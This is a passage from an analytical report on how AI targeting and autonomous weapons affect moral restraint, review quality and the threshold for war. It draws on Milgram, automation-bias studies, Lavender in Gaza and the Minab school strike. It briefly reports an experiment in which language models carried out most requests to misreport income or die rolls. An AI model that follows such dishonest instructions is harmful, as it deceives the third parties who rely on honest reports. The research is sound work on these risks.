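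Bandura relies partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, conducted mostly at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results of each version of the experiment against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

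| Position of the learner or teacher | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, without crying out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, screaming | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room; teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

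Obedience barely changed when teachers could hear the learner through a wall, but it fell when they were in the same room as him. The last version most resembles the work of targeting staff, who find and check targets for other people to attack. Haslam and colleagues also analysed 21 versions together, with 740 participants. Teachers were less obedient when the learner was closer, even after allowing for other differences between the versions.

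Distance seems to have weakened people's resistance to harmful orders, which is a serious matter in an army, but it did not make people cruel by itself. In another version, the learner was again in the next room but teachers could choose the strength of the shocks, and only one of 40 went to the maximum.

Obedience also depended on how close the person giving orders was. When the experimenter left and told the teacher to carry on alone, only 9 of 40 went to the end. A drone crew works close to its superiors and far from its victims, a combination that produced high obedience in the laboratory. An infantryman on patrol may be nearer to the enemy than to his commander. However, a drone crew's supervisors may include lawyers whose job is to prevent unlawful attacks, and obeying them would protect civilians.

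Milgram's experiments have well-known weaknesses. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out that Milgram compared versions he had run at different times, and that only men took part in the ones on distance (Medical Xpress, 2024). Haslam and colleagues add that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script. The participants' doubts could explain part of the effect of distance, because it is easier to suspect that a man is unhurt when he is behind a wall. Soldiers also differ from Milgram's volunteers because they have trained to kill and usually regard the person they attack as an enemy.

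Milgram did not test a video link, but Mel Slater and colleagues came closer in 2006, when they asked people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. All 11 participants who communicated with her only by text gave every shock, while 6 of the 23 who could see and hear her stopped early. Everyone knew she was not real, and with groups this small the difference could be chance. Still, it is a hint that a picture on a screen can restrain people even when the victim is not in the room.

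### Cheating through a machine

Milgram's participants followed instructions, but commanders also give them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined how people behave when they tell a machine what to do. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

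The others had a machine report for them. Some specified which number it should report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. Others chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine, and about 50% picked the honest set. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way.

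Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to tell the machine to lie. That would be a form of moral disengagement, but the evidence for the feeling behind it is weak, since the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought they were lying.

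A target profile is more like the written rules than the dial, because someone must specify what the weapon may attack. A commander who told a system to maximise enemy losses and let it decide how would be using something like the dial. If the results carry over to war, how much a commander has to spell out could matter more than whether a machine carries out the attack.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die game, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. The agents' behaviour differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60–95%. An explicit ban on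 misreporting, placed at the end of the instructions, reduced compliance most. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Delegating to people can also make it easier to behave badly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, who found that people sharing money through a human agent tended to choose agents who would give away the least. But in the 2022 study's own experiment, where everyone risked losing money unless the group contributed enough, groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. One likely reason is that people who had fixed an agent's behaviour in advance could not change their minds when others contributed little. A commander who sets strict limits before a battle might restrain himself in the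 same way.

All these games differ greatly from combat. The stakes were small, and lying about a die roll is plainly dishonest, whereas killing an enemy soldier may be lawful. Participants who cheated also kept the extra money, but a commander who accepts more civilian deaths may gain nothing personally. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the form of delegation changes what people ask for, but weak evidence of how much it would change decisions to kill.

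### Whether people become data points

Campaigners use the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for what happens when software sorts people into profiles and treats them accordingly. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* warns that this technology reduces living people to data points, and that a machine does not distinguish between a "who" and a "what". This is true of the machine, but a machine has no moral standards to disengage from, so the psychological claim has to be about the people who use or support the weapon. Reducing people to data does not necessarily stop others from caring about them, since hospitals also turn patients into numbers and most doctors still care about their patients.

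Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, observes that nobody had tested this claim. He distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and arouses contempt or disgust, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which treats them as objects or data and leads to indifference. Wartime propaganda has often relied on the animalistic kind, while campaigners mainly fear that AI targeting will produce the mechanistic kind.

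To test both, Lushenko and his co-authors surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis. They presented the target of an American drone strike in either words or pictures, and varied whether an operator or a machine made the decision. In November 2025 Lushenko reported only his expectations. He thought pictures presenting people as objects might affect support more than words comparing them to animals. In June 2026, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies*, a conference abstract on the American survey, still described the claim as untested.

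His earlier surveys offer some indirect evidence. Changing the target's skin colour, location, sex or role did not increase Americans' support for drone strikes, but support was highest in the control groups, which were given none of these details. Lushenko infers that knowing more about a target may affect support. An anonymous target might therefore be easier to kill even if nobody calls him vermin. Another explanation is that people given no details imagined an obvious terrorist, and that the details made others doubt whether the target was one. The respondents were also members of the public who had not spent months choosing targets, so the surveys cannot show what that work does to officers.

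### Drone crews who watch the people they kill

The experience of American drone crews suggests that physical distance alone does not make killing easy. Some have worked in Nevada while attacking people in Afghanistan. They may watch a man for days before a strike, long enough to see him with his children, and afterwards the camera often stays on the scene so that they can count the dead. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, told *GQ* in 2013 that he had watched through an infrared camera as a man bled to death and his body became the same colour as the ground.

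Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental health problems in the raw figures. After Otto and Webber adjusted for factors such as age, previous deployments and earlier mental illness, the two groups had similar rates, so the drone pilots had not avoided the problems found among pilots who flew to war.

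Medical records may miss many cases, because a pilot who reports symptoms can lose permission to fly. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) instead surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with less than 1% in medical records. The survey figure was still below the 10% to 18% they cited for troops returning from deployment.

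Drone crews have often blamed their stress on long hours, changing shifts and a lack of staff, so their distress is not always guilt. Distress also does not necessarily stop them from firing, since an operator can feel terrible about one strike and carry out another the next day. But some crew members describe what psychologists call moral injury, the suffering of people who believe they have violated their own moral standards. This is almost the opposite of moral disengagement, and it shows that killing from thousands of miles away does not make everyone indifferent.

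### Seeing a face or reading a list

In Milgram's experiments, a victim who was farther away was also harder to see. Drones separate distance from visibility. A drone crew may be on another continent and still see a man come home to his family, while an officer at a headquarters a few miles from the front may see only that man's name, score and coordinates on a list. Bandura argues that even a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who cannot see the harm they do. If he is right, the officer may lack a restraint that the drone crew still has.

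Video can also make the operator more aggressive. A crew that has followed a man for two weeks may be eager to kill him, and in Kherson live video helped pilots hunt civilians. The effect of a list can vary just as much. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, supervisors chose the strength of supposed electric shocks for a group of people. They chose stronger shocks when the researchers had described the group in dehumanising terms, especially when several supervisors shared the responsibility. They chose milder shocks when the description was humane and each supervisor was solely responsible.

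Descriptions alone can therefore affect restraint, so the design of a target list matters. One list might give a rank, a score and an approval button, while another might also state that four children live in the house and that nobody has checked the address for a week. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a decision-support system frames its options can undermine careful judgement. An army could use the same effect to make civilians harder for its officers to overlook.

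An autonomous weapon can remove both the operator and the video feed. In the reported Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut, the drones sent back no video, so no operator had to watch anyone die. Sparing soldiers that experience is a real benefit, but their distress can also alert other people to a problem. In 2015 Bryant and three other former Air Force drone personnel wrote to President Barack Obama to condemn drone killings of innocent civilians. There is little sign that their letter changed policy, but if the programme had used only autonomous weapons, fewer witnesses could have written such a letter.

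Some distress might shift to the people who launch the weapons or inspect the damage. A soldier who does not know whether his weapon killed a child may imagine the worst or never think about it. There seem to be no studies of the mental health of people who have launched autonomous weapons against human targets.

### What a direct test would measure

Existing experiments make it plausible that delegation weakens restraint when a superior wants the attack, the victim is out of sight and the instructions are vague. None measured whether officers value human life less after working with AI targeting. The case that delegation weakens restraint is stronger for decision-support systems that hide the people being targeted than for autonomous weapons, whose commanders have hardly been studied.

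Researchers could give serving officers the same series of simulated attacks and randomly assign each officer to one of four ways of selecting targets. One group would watch live video and choose its own targets. A second would receive a list from a human analyst, and a third would receive an identical list from software. A fourth would choose the area, hours and target profile for an autonomous weapon. Researchers would need the group with the human analyst to tell whether any change came from AI or from relying on someone else's work. The third group would also have to believe that its list was as accurate as the analyst's, because an officer with a better tool may reasonably approve more attacks.

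The main measure would be how many expected civilian deaths an officer accepts for a fixed military gain. Suppose officers accept up to two expected civilian deaths to destroy an ammunition truck when an analyst proposes the attack, but up to four when software proposes it. The truck is worth the same in both cases, so they give each civilian life about half as much weight when the proposal comes from software. If the limit stays at two, the software has not made them value life less in this sense, however calm they feel. For the autonomous weapon, the researchers would compare the total civilian deaths that officers expected and accepted when they activated it.

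Such a study would have to last for months to detect the gradual change that the prison guard described. Researchers would also need to compare its results with armies' records of real operations, because officers in a simulation know that nobody will die. Those records would have to include the attacks that officers turned down, because a list of completed strikes doesn't show how often officers refused.

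## What happens when machines propose targets and people approve them

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot in the war with Iran. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* also quotes him as saying that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. At that speed, a decision-support system can produce so many targets that the person approving them has little time to judge each one.

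### How software raises the number of attacks

An air force with plenty of bombs can still run out of targets. For each one, somebody has to find it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and get legal advice. Software speeds this up by searching incoming data, matching new reports with old ones and ranking the results. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his officers used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that a new machine had produced 100 in a day. In the United States, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

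The time available to check each target depends on how many people do the checking:

time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) / targets proposed

Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day.

| Targets proposed per day | Reviewers | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 400 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 400 | 200 | 4 hours |

Restoring the original four hours would take 190 more reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving that made the software attractive. Twelve minutes may still be enough for some targets. A reviewer who has the maps and recent images on one screen can work faster than one who has to request them, and a tank in an open field needs less study than a house. The risk is greatest for people or buildings that look civilian, because checking them means gathering facts that the software did not supply.

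### Whether people accept wrong advice from a machine

A reviewer in a hurry may simply trust the software. This automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the main experiment on this in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which could be right or wrong, and the participant could switch to it. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested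 or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure how readily people follow AI, not just how often they follow it mistakenly.

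In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They separated good advice from bad and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The table covers the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all disagreements with the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
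| Rejected a right AI answer, as a share of all disagreements with the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of accepting the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the top row make automation bias look rarer than it was, because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right. The cadets were much better than the public at resisting bad advice, though in both groups the more common failure was rejecting good advice. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The cadets still accepted fewer wrong answers after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill.

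These results suggest that future officers don't simply obey a machine, and that training may help. But the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer who approves targets usually starts from the software's proposal. The cadets could also compare the wings and tail with a printed guide, and no such guide exists for deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate, so a system that is nearly always right could make its reviewers less careful. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

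### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system he said the Israeli military had used to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Progressive Hub, which reprinted the article.

The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Democracy Now! reports that it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb, reportedly "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A tracking system called Where's Daddy? alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family.

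Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen those people or looking at the underlying intelligence, according to an excerpt in Longreads (2024). One source called the reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, compared with more than two years at ten minutes each.

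According to Ynet, unnamed sources also told reporters that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of Lavender's choices and found 90% correct, which persuaded the army to use it widely. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking that each target was male would have removed hardly any of them.

The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one low-ranking militant, and far more for a leader (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army could target only senior operatives this way, and only after a thorough assessment.

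The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently, and it denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to the AI Incident Database. It told the Guardian that it attacked only military targets and followed the rule of proportionality.

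These accounts are partly compatible. A database that ranks people by their likely membership of Hamas could work as a kill list if officers had orders to go through it from the top. The military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. But a written rule that analysts must check targets and one anonymous officer's estimate of 20 seconds are not enough to establish how carefully reviewers generally checked targets or how long they took. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024)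 examined four digital tools that the military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Later reporting supported the claims about permitted deaths more than those about the software. In December 2024 The New York Times described an order, issued within hours of the Hamas attack, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The military admitted that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The military disputed the figures, and the true share could be higher because Israel may have killed fighters it had not identified.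 None of these reports gives a separate count of deaths from attacks that software proposed.

### How the school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon has investigated but has not released its findings, although members of Congress have demanded them (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, July 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Its two main reports appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

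The reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg's June report gave nearly 200 dead, about 120 of them children, and its September report gave more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said more than 165, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

The mistake started with an old American intelligence label that classified the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The land had once been part of a military compound. But builders had added separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

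In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official targeting database, a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The database's planned replacement is years behind schedule.

The New Indian Express reports that the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack and that, after negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This rate doesn't show how long each review took, since the reviews came earlier and several people could work at once. Officials said staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work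 on target lists that had once taken hours. The school went into Maven under its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Several people should still have been able to stop the attack. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and Centcom vetted targets before the campaign. But the officials said confidence in the school's classification as a military site stayed high throughout. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team. In such a review, the team maps the civilians around a target and looks for safer ways to attack. The review was not mandatory and might not have caught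 the error.

The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If they did, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. An automatic check therefore seems to have been feasible, but Palantir had not necessarily promised one.

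In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to the Hindustan Times. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on them. People have a legal duty to verify a target whatever software they use, so a defect in Maven would not by itself rebut the mission's finding.

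### How much of the harm came from the software

Civilian deaths depend on the number of attacks and how many civilians die in each. Software mainly affects the number of attacks, while commanders decide how many deaths to accept. In this invented example, an army kills as many civilians in each attack as its rules allow.

| | 2 civilian deaths per attack | 15 civilian deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
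| 100 attacks | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 attacks | 2,000 | 15,000 |

Adding the software under the strict rule causes 1,800 more deaths, and relaxing the rule without the software causes 1,300 more. Doing both causes 14,800 more, not the 3,100 that the separate effects add up to. Most of the increase occurs only when both changes are made, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage the software caused.

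If the officers' account of Gaza is right, the campaign there resembles the bottom right of the table. Lavender supplied thousands of names. Commanders chose to use it against junior militants, accepted that one name in ten was wrong, and decided that killing one junior militant could justify 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues therefore attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. An unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article also treats the civilian deaths as a human decision.

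Radeljić describes AI as an active participant in the violence rather than a neutral instrument. But policy is the more powerful safeguard in this case, because applying a rule that allowed no civilian deaths to Lavender's list would have led to very few attacks on family homes. The length of the list still matters, since fewer people die under a permissive rule if an army has few names to apply it to. Without Lavender, the military might have attacked fewer people, or it might have bombed whole districts with less information about who was in them, as Russia did in Grozny in 1999 and 2000 without any such system.

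The software probably mattered less in Minab. The wrong label was years older than the war, and staff working from a printed list could have made the same mistake. More time might not have helped either, since people had reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting the entry. They needed different information, which the 2019 analyst or a web search could have provided. Maven made such a large opening attack easier to prepare and, if the officials are right, gave some staff the impression that it was checking the intelligence. Those officials may have reasons to blame software or budget cuts for a failure that involved their own colleagues, and Palantir has reasons to blame the data.

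### What human approval is worth

Even when approval is hurried, investigators can find out who authorised the attack, and that person can still catch an obvious mistake. But the approver can be unfairly blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

To have real control over an attack, the approver needs time, information from outside the proposal, and the authority to refuse. The table compares what unnamed sources have said about each.

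| What the approver needs | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds for each target, according to one officer | Days for more than 1,000 targets; no figure for each |
| Separate information | No requirement to look at the raw intelligence | Reviewers trusted a label that was years out of date |
| Authority to refuse | Officers felt constant pressure to supply more targets | No report that anyone tried to refuse |

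Giving commanders more authority to refuse would not have prevented the Minab attack, because nobody involved in approving it seems to have doubted the target. In Gaza, an officer with more time and better information might still have approved the same attack, because the rules allowed it. A law that required only human approval would have permitted both attacks.

Armies could test whether their reviewers catch the software's mistakes. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, since good software would also produce one. But if 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, at least nine in ten of the wrong ones get through. A more direct test would be to slip false targets into the queue during exercises, such as a school still labelled as a military site, and count how many the reviewers catch.

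### When software also decides what to look for

Philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks the next generation of decision-support systems will make human approval worth even less. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) is about agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps and carry them out using sensors, databases and other software. A commander could tell such an agent that one of several trucks might be carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent would decide what data to collect, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to ask a person for help. It might also accept lower confidence because it had stored a case in which shade from trees changed a vehicle's apparent colour.

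Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that battle-management systems such as Anduril's Lattice already work this way. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

Davidovic argues that for human judgement to be meaningful, it must be a key part of why an army attacked one target and not another. Often the reason lies in how someone combined and interpreted the intelligence. When an AI agent does that work, it makes the choices that matter, and the person who approves the target has little influence on them. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future.

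Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that keeps changing its goals and drawing on new memories can produce results that neither its developers nor the commander's intentions explain. She also doubts that people could supervise the agent in real time without using another AI system, which would have to interpret events as well.

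Her argument seems too strong for some uses. An agent that found a tank and then showed the commander three clear photographs would leave him with a real decision, because he could check the conclusion without repeating the search. Her argument is much more convincing for a target like a suspected militant, where the evidence might be thousands of phone records that only the agent had examined. Commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to show them, but a staff officer can explain his choice and answer for it. Her requirement also does not guarantee a good decision. In Minab, an incorrect human classification was central to the explanation of the attack.

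### Limits that do not depend on approving each attack

The UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The ICRC has tried to make such a requirement concrete. For the autonomous weapons it would not ban, it proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles. It would also limit how long and over what area a weapon can operate and how many attacks it can make, and would keep it away from places where civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. These limits reduce what a commander has to predict when activating the weapon.

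The ICRC wrote these limits for autonomous weapons, but some could be adapted for decision-support systems. An army could set a maximum number of proposals for each reviewer and slow the campaign when reviewers reached it, though a government that wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day would dislike this. The army could also require stronger evidence to target houses and individuals than to target tanks, and have someone outside the targeting team check any building that civilians might use.

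An expiry date on intelligence would be the equivalent of a time limit. According to The New York Times, targeting staff for the Minab strike used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. An expiry date would have forced them to get a new image, but this would have saved the school only if someone had then recognised the playground and changed the label.

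## Whether fewer soldiers at risk make war easier to start

Limits on targeting protect people only once a war has begun. Many critics fear that machines will also make governments more willing to start one. According to this threshold argument, leaders expect to lose support at home when soldiers die, so they fight only if they have a lot to gain. If machines replace the soldiers, leaders will expect to lose less support and will use force for smaller gains.

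The argument is mainly about danger to soldiers rather than the loss of human judgement. A remotely piloted drone, like a cruise missile, keeps its crew as safe as an autonomous weapon would, even though a person makes every decision. Autonomy could strengthen any effect on the decision to go to war, because a few people could launch many weapons that jamming would not stop. Decision-support software doesn't move soldiers out of danger, but it saves staff and time, as Maven did before the opening attack on Iran. Evidence about piloted drones is therefore a fair test of whether reducing the danger to soldiers makes war easier to start, though it can't show how much autonomy would add.

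### How casualties restrain governments

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. They also cite research suggesting that Americans will tolerate the risk of casualties to secure an important national interest. Casualties should therefore restrain leaders most when the public sees little at stake.

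The restraint is partly legal. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into a conflict, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress lets them stay. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* warns that this law might become obsolete, because a president who sent only machines could claim to have deployed no troops. The law also does not require presidents to report CIA operations, and the CIA has flown its own armed drones.

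Two administrations have already used a similar argument. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers held that the air campaign in Libya could continue past 60 days, partly because American forces there faced little danger. In November 2025 an official in Donald Trump's administration gave a similar reason for continuing to attack boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Drones carried out most of those attacks, from too far away for the crews to hurt any Americans. Neither campaign depended on autonomous weapons, so the attackers' safety was enough to weaken a legal check on war.

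Governments that voters cannot remove have less to fear from casualties. Russia has accepted hundreds of thousands of them in Ukraine. But after an unpopular call-up in 2022, it turned to large payments to attract volunteers, so even for Russia, soldiers are expensive and recruiting them carries political risks.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. They assume that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian deaths than conventional war, but argue that an increase in the number of wars could still outweigh the lives saved in each. They expect governments to face less protest at home over attacking a much weaker country. They also expect more small clashes between equally matched countries, any of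 which could grow.

Suppose ten wars would kill 10,000 people each, or 100,000 in total. If machines cut the deaths in each war by 40%, it would take about 17 wars to reach the same total. If they cut the deaths by only 10%, it would take 11 or 12. The argument can therefore succeed even if machines make each war less deadly, but making it requires an estimate of how many more wars there would be.

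Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield, with machines working alongside soldiers. This would keep some soldiers in danger so that their government hesitates before fighting. In a 2010 article defending drones, Bradley Strawser argued that commanders should not make soldiers take risks that do not help a just mission. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could reply that soldiers on the ground restrain their own leaders and can also make an occupation more humane.

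### War as a failure to bargain

Putting fewer soldiers at risk does not by itself explain why wars start, because it also makes a government's threats more believable, and the other side may give in. The standard way to think about this comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon started from the puzzle of why governments fight at all. Most wars end in a settlement, and fighting destroys lives and money first, so both governments would do better to agree on the same settlement at the start.

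Suppose that sides A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as a province, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the stake. On average, war is then worth

to A: p − a

to B: (1 − p) − b

A will accept any share of at least p − a. B will concede a share of up to p + b, because beyond that it would do better to fight. The settlements that both prefer to war lie between these two limits, so the width of the bargaining range is

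(p + b) − (p − a) = a + b

The table shows what happens to this range when p is 0.6 and the costs change.

| | A's cost | B's cost | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new weapons | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Both costs fall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| A's cost falls and B's rises | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

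Walsh and Schulzke contrast drones with nuclear weapons in these terms. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by making them enormously destructive, which widens the range. Drones instead reduce what the side that has them stands to lose in a war. But the last row shows that the range can also widen. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that AI may make it easier to harm an enemy as well as to avoid harm. A country whose machines can do great damage at little risk to itself could then get what it wants by threatening to use them.

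Weapons that reduce A's losses in war make it demand more, even if no war follows. If A already holds 0.45 of the province, it has no reason to fight while its losses from war would be worth 0.20 of the province. Once those losses fall to 0.05, A will fight unless it gets another tenth of the province. B would rather give up that tenth than fight, so in this simple version A's new weapons lead to a concession without war, though the people who live in the transferred area may not consider the outcome peaceful.

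War breaks out only if something stops the two sides from reaching a settlement inside the range. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) reviews the three possible obstacles that Fearon considered. One is that the stake cannot be divided, like the baby in the King Solomon story. Fearon thought this was rarely the real obstacle, because one side can compensate the other, as the United States did when it paid Spain for the Philippines.

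Another cause of war is that a rising power cannot bind itself to a deal. It may promise to accept half of a disputed province, then demand the rest in ten years, when it is stronger. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight now. AI could create this problem if one country expected another to overtake it with an army of machines, regardless of how the machines affected casualties.

The remaining cause is hidden information. Each side knows its own strength and willingness to suffer better than its opponent does. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, so its opponent cannot rely on what it says.

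### Whose costs fall

A narrower range does not always make war more likely, even though it leaves less room for error. The following calculation, which is this report's and not Fearon's, shows this by adding hidden information to the model.

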